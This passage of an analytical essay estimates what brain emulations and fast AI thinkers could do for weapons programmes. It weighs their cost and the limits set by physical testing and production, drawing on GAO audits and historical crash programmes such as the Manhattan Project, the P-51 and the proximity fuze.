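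A small error would be more dangerous to a military user than a large one, because it would take longer to notice. Suppose, for illustration, that a faulty rule strengthened the average synapse by an extra 0.1 percent each day and nothing corrected it. After a year of experience, synapses would be 44 percent too strong on average. An emulation running at five times real time would reach that point in about ten weeks.

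Testers could catch some of this by asking the emulation questions that the living expert had answered before the scan. But to find out how it behaves after a year of work, they would have to run it for a year of its own time, which would cost at least $70 million. Every correction to the learning rules would require another long test.

### What the first few could do

No one has tried an emulation at any job, so the requirements below are rough judgements.

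| Use | Fidelity | Speed | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a rare expert | The expert's own knowledge and judgement; memory lasting months | Real time | 1 to 10 |
| Code-breaking | Exceptional mathematical ability; memory lasting months | As fast as possible | A few |
| Intelligence analysis | Knowledge of a country or subject; memory lasting weeks | Real time | A few for hard questions, thousands for bulk reading |
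| War planning | Sound judgement under pressure; memory lasting days | Up to five times real time | 5 to 20 |
| Secret advice | Sound judgement; memory lasting hours | Real time | 1 |
| Short tasks from a saved state | The expert's existing knowledge; memory lasting minutes | Real time | 1 or more |

Copying an expert makes most sense when their experience can't be replaced. The United States last tested a nuclear weapon in 1992, so the designers who took part in live tests are retiring or dead, and hiring can't replace them. An emulation could keep one of them at work indefinitely. But scanning would destroy the brain, so the government would have to sacrifice a healthy expert or wait until one was dying, when the brain might already be damaged.

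Emulated code-breakers could not break a modern cipher by trying every key, however many of them there were. A 128-bit key has about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ possible values, and a machine that tried $10^{18}$ of them a second would need about ten trillion years to try them all. The emulations would have to find a mathematical weakness, which might take a gifted person months of connected thought. An emulation without lasting memory would be useless for this. One that could remember might succeed, but so might the living mathematician it was copied from, and there may be no weakness to find.

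Much intelligence work is reading. An emulation that ran at five times real time, read 250 words per subjective minute and never stopped would read 1.8 million words a day, at a cost of almost $1 million. That is too expensive for sifting intercepted messages, but it might be worth paying to answer a few questions that require deep knowledge of one country, such as whether a general's odd phrasing is a threat.

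War planners could use emulations to run the same crisis repeatedly with the same fresh players, which is impossible with human staff because they remember the last game. Anna Salamon described the method in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman. She had safety research in mind, and pointed out that the owner of an emulation can test a person, start the person again from the beginning and test again. Six emulated officers could play a 24-hour crisis in under five hours for about $1.2 million, and a hundred repeats would cost $115 million. The planners would learn how often these six emulations escalate, but if a faulty learning rule had made the emulations a little rash, the planners might blame the war plan.

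Being able to erase an emulation's memory would help keep advice secret. A minister could describe a planned operation to an emulated strategist, hear the objections, and have the operators erase the session so that the strategist could not leak the plan. The operators could still leak it, and anyone who stole the saved file would have the strategist too, although copying 3.5 petabytes over a 10-gigabit-per-second line would take about a month. Governments already get secret advice from small circles of cleared advisers, so this use adds more convenience than power.

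An emulation without lasting memory could manage only short tasks. Salamon describes saving a copy "at a moment of peak productivity" and going back to it whenever the emulation tires. Operators could start the emulated expert rested, brief it for ten minutes and save its state. Each restart would begin with the briefing fresh in mind, so they would pay for the briefing only once. At cloud prices of about $20 per terabyte per month, storing the state would cost $70,000 a month, less than the cost of running the emulation for two hours. A ten-minute opinion on an unfamiliar missile part would cost about $6,700, compared with about $33 from a hired specialist.

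An emulation could not carry out a long project through repeated restarts. It could leave itself notes, but after a few sessions it would spend most of its time reading them. A hundred restarts of one person also would not give a hundred independent opinions.

### What a ministry would pay

Suppose a ministry can either emulate a weapons specialist or hire one at $200 an hour. An emulation that learns as people do would presumably also need sleep and rest. If it worked half the time and computing cost $40,000 an hour, each working hour would cost $80,000 at real-time speed, or $16,000 at five times real time. For ordinary work, the emulation would match the hired specialist's price only if computing fell to $100 an hour at real-time speed, or $500 an hour at five times real time.

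The comparison changes if specialists are scarce. Running one emulation for a year costs $350 million, enough to hire 875 specialists for 2,000 hours each. At five times real time, the emulation would work about 21,900 hours, the same as eleven specialists. Even if duplicated effort is severe ($\lambda = 0.5$), the 875 specialists would do about thirty people's work, far more than the emulation's eleven. But with the same duplication, if the ministry could find fewer than about 120 qualified people, the emulation would do more than all of them together. At real-time speed, that threshold falls to about five people.

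Money is also a poor measure where one person's judgement is holding up a whole programme. Take a missile programme that costs $2 billion a year. If a year's use of the emulation brings the finish forward by 2.1 months, the saving covers the $350 million. If it brings the finish forward by six months, the ministry could pay up to $1 billion a year, or about $114,000 an hour. That is slightly above the price of an unpruned emulation with its learning variables at full precision. **A defence ministry might therefore pay more than $100,000 an hour for the right person, but only a few hundred dollars for ordinary skilled labour.**

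These calculations leave out the cost of making the emulation. A $4 billion scan, spread over ten years, would add $400 million a year and raise the break-even saving from 2.1 months to 4.5. If the first emulation cost $30 billion, no single programme of this size could justify the expense. A government would have to treat it as an investment in later, cheaper emulations.

### If AI does the work first

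For most of the uses above, a state with good AI would gain little from emulations. The comparisons so far have been with people, but by late 2026 AI agents already do a great deal of skilled work, including software tasks that would take a person a day or more, at a tiny fraction of these prices. If a leading AI model needs 8 to 16 chips per copy, the 20,000 chips that hold one emulation could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of the model. Schons's date for the first human emulation is about twenty years away, and AI will probably improve before then.

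A lead in emulation would matter most if governments banned advanced AI, if armed forces distrusted it, or if it stopped improving. A ban might not leave much room for emulations, since inspectors looking for forbidden AI would also notice a cluster of 20,000 chips. Distrust is more plausible. Salamon argued that emulations are a "relatively known quantity" because they have human values, and a general might prefer the copied mind of a trusted colleague to an AI whose goals nobody can verify. That preference would be reasonable only if the copy was accurate, and testers would find slow errors in its learning rules hardest to rule out. AI could also stop improving, but nothing in its recent progress suggests that it will.

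The price of running an emulation might fall by orders of magnitude, though nobody has shown that the necessary compression is possible, and the saving could be anywhere from almost nothing to more than a thousandfold. If an emulated mind could run on the 15 chips implied by Carlsmith's estimate of the computing power needed for the brain's tasks, it would cost $30 an hour, and it would be cheaper than the $200 specialist even if it rested half the time. Cheaper chips would not help emulations catch up with AI, because they would make AI cheaper too. Only savings specific to emulation would narrow the gap, and at 15 chips an emulation would still need about as much hardware as a copy of a leading AI model does now.

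## What would still take time if thinking were fast?

Faster thinking shortens only the part of a weapons programme that consists of thinking. The rest is physical time, which goes on building prototypes, firing them on a test range and equipping a factory. Suppose a programme needs $P$ years of physical work and $C$ years of thinking at the ordinary pace, and emulations speed up the thinking by a factor $s$. The whole programme then takes

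$$T = P + \frac{C}{s}$$

years. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made the same argument about processors in 1967: adding more of them speeds up only the part of a program that can run in parallel.

For example, a ten-year programme might consist of seven years of thinking and three years of physical time. A tenfold speedup in thinking would cut the seven years to 0.7, so the programme would take 3.7 years. A thousandfold speedup would cut the thinking to two and a half days, but the programme would still take just over three years. The table shows the results for different amounts of physical time.

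| Physical time in a ten-year programme | Thinking 5 times faster | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.8 years | 1.9 years | 1.0 year |
| 3 years | 4.4 years | 3.7 years | 3.0 years |
| 6 years | 6.8 years | 6.4 years | 6.0 years |

A state that needs one year for physical work and has a fivefold speedup in thinking would finish before a rival that needs three years for physical work and has a thousandfold speedup.

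The factor $s$ depends on the number of emulations as well as their speed. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that a hundredfold increase in research effort makes research only about thirty times faster, because researchers get in each other's way. With $s = 30$, the ten-year programme would take 3.2 years. Early emulations would save much less time. If the programme already employs 5,000 engineers, adding fifty emulations at five times real time, the equivalent of 250 to 1,250 experts, would speed up the thinking by 5 to 12 percent and save four to nine months. If the state could somehow use all 5,000 emulations that 100 million H100-equivalents might run, the programme would take a little over four years.

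The formula also assumes that thinking and physical work happen one after the other, whereas a real programme does some of both at once. Suppose the same state builds a factory while its engineers work on the design. The factory takes four years and the design takes seven, so the factory causes no delay. The three years of tests need missiles from that factory. If the engineers work ten times faster, they finish the design in about eight months but still wait four years for the factory, so the programme takes seven years instead of the 3.7 that the formula predicts. A ministry that estimated its physical time from old schedules would therefore probably underestimate it.

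### What sets the pace of each stage

GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), a yearly audit for the US Congress, gives the time major American weapon programmes take to reach initial operational capability, the point at which the first units can operate and maintain the weapon. The 43 programmes it lists as having reached that point took 132 months on average, or 11 years. Another 17 that have not reached it are expected to take 149 months.

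GAO's accounts of individual programmes show what delayed them, though GAO does not divide these years into thinking and physical time. All the examples in the table come from the audit.

| Stage | What sets the pace | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | Thinking, plus laboratory work on unproven technologies | 18 of 40 fast-track programmes started with immature technologies |
| Design | Thinking, plus tests of individual parts | An assault aircraft took 16 months to get from its preliminary design review to virtual prototypes |
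| Prototype | Materials, tooling, suppliers | The same aircraft needs about 19 more months before a physical prototype reaches the test site |
| Test | Ranges, launch aircraft, missiles to fire | Old aircraft that were often unfit to fly delayed a nuclear cruise missile by four months |
| Redesign | Thinking, then new parts and another test | Software faults found in testing helped to make a radar-hunting missile more than two years late |
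| Production | Tooling, skilled workers, suppliers | Some destroyers are up to 55 months late, partly because shipyards cannot hire enough people at the wages they pay |
| Training | Practice time, equipment to practise on | A helicopter missed its date by at least 14 months because too few aircraft were available to retrain pilots |

The assault aircraft is the Army's Future Long Range Assault Aircraft, meant to fly faster and farther than the Black Hawk helicopter. Its designers held the preliminary review in March 2024 and received virtual prototypes in July 2025. The manufacturer plans to move the first physical prototype to its test facility in early 2027, and the first flight should be in early 2028, about 47 months after the review and 31 months after the virtual prototypes. If those 31 months were all physical work, designers working ten times faster would cut the total to about 33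 months.

Some of the 31 months must be spent thinking, though. The aircraft is too heavy, and its engineers are still looking for ways to lighten it. The Army moved the prototype's delivery up by at least three months, and program officials told GAO that this limited how much weight they could remove in time. A team that thought five times faster might have met the new date with a lighter aircraft.

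The Long Range Standoff weapon, a nuclear cruise missile, started development around 2021. Flight tests began in October 2024, operational testing should start in September 2027, and the Air Force expects the first usable missiles by November 2030. Each of these three phases lasts about three years. When audited, the missile had made nine test flights and had 27 to go before September 2027, which requires more than double the earlier rate. Emulated engineers could rewrite the test plan overnight, but they would still need an aircraft fit to carry the missile.

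Some delays come from budgets, approvals and legal notice periods rather than from thinking or physical work. The Army ordered launchers for its third battery of hypersonic missiles six months late because Congress had passed only a stopgap budget. The makers of the new presidential aircraft need approval for 80 plans for certifying it as airworthy, and by October 2025 the Air Force had approved seven. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the American drug regulator, which met to consider the Pfizer-BioNTech covid vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the law required 15 days' notice of the meeting. A frightened government could waive rules like these or let emulations do the reviewing. Either would save time but risk missing faults that a slower review would have caught.

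### How fast thinkers could cut the physical time

Physical time is only partly fixed, because planners decide how many tests to run and in what order. If a programme needs $n$ tests, runs $k$ of them at once, and each round takes $\tau$ years, testing takes

$$P_{\text{test}} = \frac{n}{k}\,\tau,$$

with $n/k$ rounded up to a whole number of rounds. Twelve tests in a row at three months each take three years. Running four at a time cuts this to nine months. If better planning also made half the tests unnecessary, the remaining six would need two rounds, or six months. With thinking a thousand times faster and no other physical work, the illustrative ten-year programme would then take about half a year. This is the best reply to anyone who treats Amdahl's law as a fixed barrier.

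Those savings require enough hardware and tests that don't depend on each other's results. Flying four missiles in the same week requires four finished missiles, and there is no point in flying the fourth that week if its design depends on what happens to the first. The Army and Navy have had this problem with their shared hypersonic missile. After problems in early flights, they stopped production until a test succeeded, which created a bottleneck afterwards. The stops and starts also made it hard for the contractor to keep workers in the same jobs, so they learned less from each batch. GAO lists the supply of missiles for testing as one of the main risks to fielding the weapon on ships.

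The effect of choosing tests better is harder to assess. At five times real time, an emulated engineer would experience 15 months during a three-month round, enough to study the last result at length and work out which test would be most informative. That would probably eliminate some tests, but there is no evidence on how many. With that much time to think, an organisation might also find more things to test.

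Another way to save time is to start production before testing ends. The Navy did this with its AARGM-ER radar-hunting missile, but testing uncovered software and hardware problems, and the first deliveries slipped from late 2023 to mid-2026. The Air Force has taken a similar risk with its T-7A training jet, planning a production decision in April 2026 although most development testing will run until April 2028. Overlap saves time unless the factory has to rework what it has already made. Emulated engineers should make rework less likely by catching more design errors before anything is built.

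Engineers can also design around parts that factories already make. For its Mid-Range Capability, the Army took two existing Navy missiles, adapted the Navy's ship launcher and put it in a container that existing Army vehicles could carry. The F-15EX, a new version of a fighter that first flew in 1972, reached full-rate production within five years of the start of its fast-track programme. But using existing parts does not always make a project fast. Fitting commercial engines to the B-52 bomber will take the Air Force 14 years from the start of the programme to the first usable aircraft.

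Using existing parts also limits how superior the weapons can be. Weapons many generations ahead of rivals' will probably need materials, engines or sensors that no factory makes yet.

### Where simulation can replace tests

Simulation could save the most time, because a computer can run thousands of trials in the time it takes to prepare one flight. American programmes make limited use of it. Of 48 that GAO examined, only four were developing or planning a full digital twin, a virtual copy of the weapon that is updated with data from the real one. Cost is one reason, and the Army decided that a twin of its hypersonic weapon was not worthwhile for three batteries. A programme with many emulated engineers could build many more of these models.

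Simulations would still need real data to check them against. The Army placed two of its new air-defence radars in Guam and uses their data in simulations before going to the test range. Radars suit this approach because they can run all day, producing plenty of data. The new nuclear cruise missile will spend most of its life in storage, so its planned digital twin will never fully match the physical weapon.

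Nuclear warheads are the best test of how far simulation can go. The United States carried out 1,054 nuclear tests before it stopped in 1992. Under a programme called stockpile stewardship, its weapons laboratories take apart a sample of warheads each year, look for signs of ageing, and calculate whether any change would affect the explosion. They check their computer models against records of the old tests. They also run smaller experiments, including some that compress plutonium with explosives without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. El Capitan, the supercomputer that could in theory hold one emulation, does much of the computing.

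This has let the laboratories keep old designs in service for more than thirty years and refurbish several of them without a full test. But they are studying small changes to weapons they once exploded, and no wholly new warhead design has entered the American stockpile since testing stopped.

Predictions about conditions without such data have been much worse. The National Ignition Facility, a laser laboratory in California, tries to make small capsules of hydrogen release more fusion energy than the laser delivers to them. Simulations suggested it could succeed by 2012. It first succeeded in December 2022, after years of experiments had exposed effects the simulations modeled poorly. In 1954 the designers of an American hydrogen bomb expected an explosion of about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute almost nothing.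 Faster thinking would have corrected that assumption only if it had led someone to measure the reaction.

Simulation can replace many tests of a slightly better missile, but fewer tests of a weapon that works in a new way. This is a problem for a state seeking a decisive advantage, because the weapons most likely to provide one have the least test data. More computing would help somewhat, but chips used for simulation would not be available to run emulations.

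### Software has little physical time

Software development can go much faster. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how AI agents translated Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from one programming language to another in 11 days. The original had 535,496 lines of code. Sumner, who created Bun and now works at Anthropic, thought a small team of engineers would have needed a year, which would make the agents about 33 times faster.

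The agents were copies of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and at one stage 64 worked at once. For each agent that wrote code, at least two others looked for mistakes in it. At their peak, the agents produced about 1,300 lines a minute. Beforehand, Sumner spent three hours working out with the model how to translate common patterns, and he tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448.

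A quick, reliable test made this possible. Bun already had a test suite with about a million checks, written in a third language, so the same tests worked on the new version. An agent could check its work without waiting for a test range or a prototype. The job was also unusually well defined because the old program showed what the new one had to do, whereas a future weapon has no working version to translate.

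Even this project had some waiting that faster thinking would not have removed. The code repository was too big to give every agent its own copy, and when the agents shared one they disrupted each other's work. Sumner also banned slow commands, including the one that compiles the code, while the agents made their first translation. In a software project, this machine time corresponds to $P$, but it lasts minutes or hours instead of months.

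Weapons contain a lot of software, and faults in it can delay the rest of the programme. In the AARGM-ER programme, software accounts for 0.6 percent of the acquisition cost, yet GAO names it as a main cause of the delays. Emulated programmers could probably have found some of those faults before anyone flew the missile. They might have helped even more with OCX, the ground control system for GPS satellites. OCX is mostly software, so the time needed for physical work cannot explain why it spent over 13 years in development and cost more than $7 billion before the Air Force's acquisition chief recommended cancelling it.

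OCX suggests that physical steps take up a smaller share of some slow programmes than their length implies. It is also a reason for caution about $C$, because the programme struggled to account for what its users wanted, and faster engineers working from the wrong requirements would have reached the wrong result sooner.

### From one working weapon to an arsenal

A tested design has little military use until factories make it in quantity. The Army began receiving early versions of its Precision Strike Missile, a ballistic missile fired from existing rocket launchers, in September 2023. It had received nearly 100 by the time of the audit and wants a total of more than 800 by the end of September 2030. Reaching that total would require factories to produce the missiles four or five times faster than they have so far.

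Suppose, for illustration, that a factory starts at $r_0$ missiles a year and doubles its rate every $D$ years. The time it needs to make $Q$ missiles is

$$t = D \log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{Q \ln 2}{r_0 D}\right).$$

The table starts from 40 missiles a year.

| Production rate doubles every | Time to make 500 | Time to make 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 12.5 years | 250 years |
| 2 years | 4.8 years | 12.9 years |
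| 1 year | 3.3 years | 7.4 years |
| 6 months | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |

Producing a large arsenal could therefore take longer than the whole accelerated development programme. A state could start production at a higher rate by converting other factories, as governments have done in wartime, or it could choose a weapon that it needs only in small numbers.

Better management would help a factory only until another input ran short. The maker of the Navy's new destroyer radar built a digital twin of its production line and can now trace and correct faults quickly. The company makes radars faster than the shipyards build ships, and the Navy had eight complete radars in storage at the time of the audit. The Navy has invested nearly $1 billion in the two shipyards since 2021, but they still miss their hiring targets. Emulated engineers could simplify a hull so that it needed less welding, but people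 would have to do the remaining welding until robots could.

### How fast could automated industry double?

If robots did all the physical work, factories could make their own workforce, and production could grow much faster. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates that a fully automated economy using American production methods could double its output about once a year. The estimated doubling time is still under two years after allowing for the time it takes to build things.

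The estimate comes from official tables that show what each of 402 American industries bought from the others in 2017, and from companion tables of the buildings and machines that each one owns. Let $x$ be a list of every industry's output. A table $A$ gives what each industry uses up per unit of output, including replacements for worn-out equipment, and a table $B$ gives the equipment it needs to own. In an economy that reinvests everything and grows at a steady rate $g$,

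$$x = Ax + gBx .$$

Output has to cover the goods that production uses up, $Ax$, and the new equipment for growth, $gBx$. Suppose there is a single industry, in which a dollar of yearly output uses up 50 cents of goods and requires 70 cents of equipment. The 50 cents left over buys enough equipment for another 71 cents of yearly output, so $g = 0.71$, and output doubles in $\ln 2 / 0.71$ years, just under one year. These figures are only illustrative, but the real calculation works the same way for hundreds of industries at once.

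Present economies grow far more slowly than an automated one could because new factories need people to staff them, people consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most investment replaces worn-out equipment. Binder finds that an automated economy that reinvested only half its output would still double every 20 months. Growth would not stop at once if a few jobs still needed people. If people still had to do one task in twenty, the workers released from the other nineteen could do it, and output could grow twentyfold before labour ran short.

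The first doubling would be much slower, because today's economy has few robots and few of the machines that make them. Binder expects total production to take several years to double from today's level. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and two more to double again. A leader that wanted to use its advantage within a year or two would therefore have to rely mostly on existing factories. It could not build new infrastructure within days, the speed Shulman imagined in 2008.

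Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, discuss the case for much faster growth, with doubling times as short as a week. They describe three phases: AI directs human workers, then machines copy themselves without human help, and finally factories assemble products with atomic precision. Weekly doubling would require much better technology than the 2017 methods in Binder's tables.

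Energy needs make very short doubling times hard to reach. A reader of the online essay *The Industrial Explosion* objected that the essay's shortest doubling times looked too short for a solar-powered factory that had to generate the energy to copy itself. A rough calculation supports the objection. Present solar panels take roughly a year to generate the energy used to make them. Even if all their output went into making more panels, their number could not double in less than about eight months. Doubling every week would require panels that generated that energy in ten days, or another source of power.

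The essay estimates that the number of robots will double between one and five times before their growth rate doubles. Going from yearly to weekly doubling would require the growth rate to double nearly six times, which would take roughly two to ten years. At the fast end, the world would need about 50 times as many robots as at the start, which is conceivable. At the slow end, it would need several hundred million times as many, and materials would run out long before then.

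All these estimates assume that the minds controlling the robots are cheap, which early emulations would not be. In Binder's example, a $30,000 robot that works around the clock and replaces a worker paid $30 an hour pays for itself in six weeks. A robot controlled by an emulation at $40,000 an hour would never pay for itself. Binder finds that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would barely slow the growth, but an early emulation would cost more than a thousand times as much as the worker. Until that price fell or ordinary AI took over the robots, a state could expect its emulations in a factory to serve at most as a few very good production engineers directing human workers.

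## How far have weapons programmes been compressed before?

Governments have several times tried to speed up weapons programmes by giving them all the people and money they could use. The best-known successes took roughly half to two-thirds as long as similar peacetime programmes. Most of the time saved came from building factories early, paying for several approaches at once and tolerating waste. Faster thinking would have saved some more time, but for the atomic bomb, which has the best records, it would probably have cut the total time by a quarter at most.

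In the table, a programme starts when a government or company commits itself to the project. Research had often begun earlier.

| Programme | Start | First working article | First use | Use in quantity | People and cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | August 1942 | July 1945 | August 1945 | None during the war | 125,310 people at peak; $1.9 billion |
| P-51 fighter | April 1940 | October 1940 | May 1942 | Late 1943 | A hand-picked design team; up to $40,000 per aircraft |
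| Proximity fuze | August 1940 | September 1941 | January 1943 | 1943 | A laboratory of 100, later 700, and 112 companies; $1 billion |
| Polaris missile | December 1956 | July 1960 | November 1960 | 41 submarines by 1967 | A Navy office and many contractors; several billion dollars |
| V-2 rocket | 1936 | October 1942 | September 1944 | About 3,000 fired by March 1945 | Thousands of engineers, many more forced labourers; about $500 million |
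| Ukrainian attack drones | 2022 | 2022 | 2022 | 2023 | Hundreds of companies; about $2.6 billion planned for 2025 |

### Where the Manhattan Project's time and money went

The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, spent most of its money on making the explosive material. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts total spending to the end of 1945 at $1.89 billion. Of that, 63 percent went to Oak Ridge, where plants enriched uranium (raised its share of the rare isotope uranium-235), and 21 percent went to Hanford, where reactors made plutonium. Raw materials and heavy water bring the share spent on explosive material to about 90 percent. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, received 4 percent, and other research another 4 percent.

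The workforce was just as lopsided. The historian Wellerstein (2013) writes in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* that the project hired about 485,000 people by August 1945, while Los Alamos never had more than a couple of thousand at once. In *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013), he argues that this explains why Germany never came close to a bomb. German physicists were not too far behind in their understanding, but Germany never turned it into an industrial programme.

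The uranium bomb shows most clearly that the supply of material, rather than the design work, held the project up. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Los Alamos froze the design in February 1945, and by the start of May it had everything except the 64 kilograms of uranium the bomb needed. *Manhattan Project fissile material inventories* (Wellerstein, 2025) uses declassified records to reconstruct the deliveries. Los Alamos had received 60 percent of the uranium by 22 April, 70 percent by 20 May and all of it by 17 July. The bomb destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August. Finishing the design a year earlier would not have made the bomb ready sooner, because the uranium would still have arrived in July.

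The plutonium bomb was harder to design, because explosives had to squeeze a ball of plutonium evenly from every side, a method called implosion. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021) describes hundreds of implosion experiments in late 1944 and early 1945, after which most of the scientists still wanted a full-scale test. By Wellerstein's figures, Los Alamos had enough plutonium for one bomb by about 30 May and for a second by about 27 June. It tested the first on 16 July, and the Air Forces dropped the second on Nagasaki on 9 August. Having a design ready when the plutonium arrived would therefore have saved at most about six weeks.

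### What unlimited fast physicists would have saved

Besides finishing the same designs sooner, fast thinkers might have designed a bomb that needed less uranium. After the July test, the laboratory's director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, suggested recasting the uranium for several implosion bombs, but General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, refused because he didn't want to delay the existing bomb. Fast engineers might also have got the plants running well from the start. Output of enriched uranium rose from 53 grams a day in October 1944 to 633 in August 1945, partly because the operators fixed faults and partly because more equipment came into use.

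The table gives rough upper limits for both improvements, calculated from Wellerstein's delivery figures and the illustrative assumption that an implosion design would have needed a third as much uranium.

| What faster thinking changes | Uranium ready for one bomb | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the actual course) | 17 July 1945 | None |
| The bomb needs a third as much uranium | Early February 1945 | 5 months |
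| Plants run at the August 1945 rate from October 1944 | Mid-January 1945 | 6 months |
| Both | Early November 1944 | 8 months |

Cutting eight months from a 36-month project would have shortened it by 22 percent. The real saving would probably have been smaller, because more thinking could not have installed the missing equipment, and because the early uranium was less enriched, so a bomb would have needed more of it.

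The best objection to this estimate is that better thinkers might have chosen a different kind of plant. Modern centrifuges enrich uranium with a small fraction of the electricity that the main Oak Ridge process used. But engineers did not get centrifuges to work reliably until the 1950s, and much of the work was building machines and spinning them until they broke. Emulated engineers would have had to wait for those trials too.

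Time could also have been saved before August 1942. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that 0.6 kilograms of uranium-235 would sustain an explosive chain reaction. The correct figure for a bare sphere is 46 kilograms. *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project & Comparison to Today's ENDF Data* (Chadwick, 2021) traces the error to their value for how readily fast neutrons split the nucleus, which was about eight times too high. The American physicist Merle Tuve had already published a measurement that implied a value about a third of the correct one, but Frisch and Peierls seem not to have known of it. A team of fast readers might have noticed in an afternoon that the two values conflicted, but finding the correct one required new measurements.

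According to *Trinity by the Numbers* (2021), researchers in the United States had done little or no work on how neutrons spread through a bomb until Britain shared a secret report in 1941. More thinking at that stage might have brought the whole project forward by several months, perhaps a year, if governments had acted on it.

Once the project was under way, the physicists often could not learn what they needed until the factories had produced material to test. Los Alamos first planned to fire one piece of plutonium into another with a gun, and early samples made in particle accelerators looked suitable. But the first plutonium from a reactor, in 1944, contained much more of an isotope that would have set the bomb off too soon, so the laboratory dropped this design and reorganised around implosion. Chadwick notes that large spheres of enriched uranium, which let physicists check their calculations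 directly, became available only in April 1945.

The Manhattan Project saved time by paying for several approaches before it knew which would work. It developed uranium and plutonium bombs side by side, built three kinds of enrichment plant, and spent $27 million on heavy water plants in case graphite failed in the reactors. Graphite worked, so the project made little use of the heavy water.

### The P-51 and the proximity fuze

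The P-51 Mustang, an American fighter that Britain ordered in 1940, is famous for how quickly its first prototype was built. The number of days depends on where the count starts. *The North American P-51 Mustang* gives 102 days, while History of War's *North American P-51 Mustang* counts 153 from 10 April, when Britain accepted the proposal, to the day the aircraft left the factory. The aviation writer Fredrickson gives 117 days in an article whose own start and finish dates are 127 days apart.

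All these counts leave out earlier work. *The North American P-51 Mustang* reports that the manufacturer had been designing a fighter since the summer of 1939 and had finished much of the detail before the contract. Fredrickson adds that a small trainer, which first flew in December 1939, strongly influenced the design. The finished airframe had to wait for its engine, which arrived late and did not match the drawings, so the prototype did not fly until 26 October, 47 days after the airframe was completed.

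Britain ordered 320 aircraft before the prototype existed, at no more than $40,000 each, according to the blog World War 2 In Review. The first production aircraft flew in April 1941, three months after deliveries were due to begin. A squadron received the fighter in February 1942 and flew its first combat mission in May. The four or five months spent building the prototype, for which the programme is famous, were therefore about a fifth of the 25 months from order to combat.

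This version performed poorly at high altitude, where most of the air fighting over Europe took place. In August 1942 engineers in England began fitting a Rolls-Royce Merlin engine, and the modified plane flew within about two months. It first saw combat over Europe in December 1943, according to 163d Attack Wing's *North American P-51 Mustang*. The plane could escort bombers deep into Germany, and by January 1945 the factories were making 881 Mustangs a month.

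Faster thinking might have helped the Mustang more than the atomic bomb. The Mustang's airframe and the Merlin engine both existed in October 1940, but nobody began to combine them for another 22 months. An earlier proposal could have saved up to half of the 44 months between the British order and the Merlin-powered version's first combat, if enough engines had been available. Somebody would also have had to convince the US Army. It received two Mustangs for testing in 1941 but showed little interest in them for months, and faster engineers at the factory would not have changed that.

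The proximity fuze needed more invention. It was a tiny radio set in the nose of a shell that sent out radio waves and set off the explosive when the echo from an aircraft became strong enough, at about 70 feet. Tuve led the programme, which Johns Hopkins APL's *APL and the VT Fuze* dates to August 1940, when it began investigating photoelectric, acoustic and radio fuzes together. A complete radio fuze worked in a test firing in September 1941. On 5 January 1943, 29 months after the start, a shell with the new fuze shot down a Japanese aircraft.

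The hardest part was making vacuum tubes that could survive being fired from a gun. Tuve's team put five companies to work on the problem, and all five produced tubes that worked. One company never got beyond laboratory production. Another peaked at 4,000 tubes a day, a third at 20,000, and a fourth at 260,000. The fifth made two million tubes of uneven quality before production stopped. Tuve concluded that some features of a design "unpredictably limit production". If he was right, better forecasting would not have identified the most productive company, and paying all five was the quickest way to find it.

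The Navy also took financial risks. Kolakowski's *Naval Proving Ground at Dahlgren and the Hidden History* reports that an admiral authorised $85 million of production contracts before the fuze had been used in combat. Tests continued throughout production and used up 1.8 million of the 22 million fuzes made by the end of the war. The price of a fuze fell from $732 in 1942 to $18 in 1945. Emulated engineers could have studied each failure more closely, but every change to the glass, wax or wiring would still have needed test firing from a gun.

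### Polaris, the V-2 and Ukraine's drones

Polaris was the first American ballistic missile that a submarine could launch from under water. The Navy committed to it in December 1956, aiming for service in about 1963. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, the Navy brought the date forward to 1960. It met the new date by accepting a range of 1,200 nautical miles instead of 1,500, and by cutting open an attack submarine already under construction to insert a section for 16 missiles. The first armed patrol began in November 1960, 47 months after the Navy committed to the missile. The hurry also led to a fault in the warhead's safety mechanism, discovered years later, that could have stopped many of the warheads from exploding.

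Germany's V-2, the first long-range ballistic missile, was a disappointment despite the programme's money, talent and head start. Army engineers settled its main specifications in 1936, after several years of work on smaller rockets. It first flew successfully in October 1942 and entered combat in September 1944, more than eight years after its specifications were settled. Germany fired about 3,000, each carrying roughly a tonne of explosive. British bombers dropped more than that total on Dortmund in a single raid in March 1945. The V-2 killed thousands of people, and thousands of concentration-camp prisoners died making it, but it was too inaccurate and too expensive to affect the outcome of the war. Faster engineers could have delivered it sooner, but it still would not have been worth having. They might have helped most by calculating in 1936 that bombers would do the job more cheaply.

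Ukraine's small attack drones went from idea to front line faster than anything else in the table because they needed little invention. In 2022 soldiers and volunteers began attaching explosives to racing drones, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera. The motors, cameras and batteries were already on sale. Ukraine's defence ministry bought more than 1.5 million of these drones in 2024, and in March 2025 it announced plans to buy about 4.5 million that year for about $2.6 billion, or less than $600 each. Hundreds of companies tried their own designs, and units at the front could tell them within days what had failed.

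Russia could develop weapons just as fast. Each side jammed the other's radio links and changed its own frequencies when it was jammed. Russia was then the first to widely use drones that trail an optical fibre, which radio jamming cannot affect, and Ukraine followed. Both sides had to develop weapons quickly to keep up, but doing so gave neither a lasting lead.

### How much faster than peacetime?

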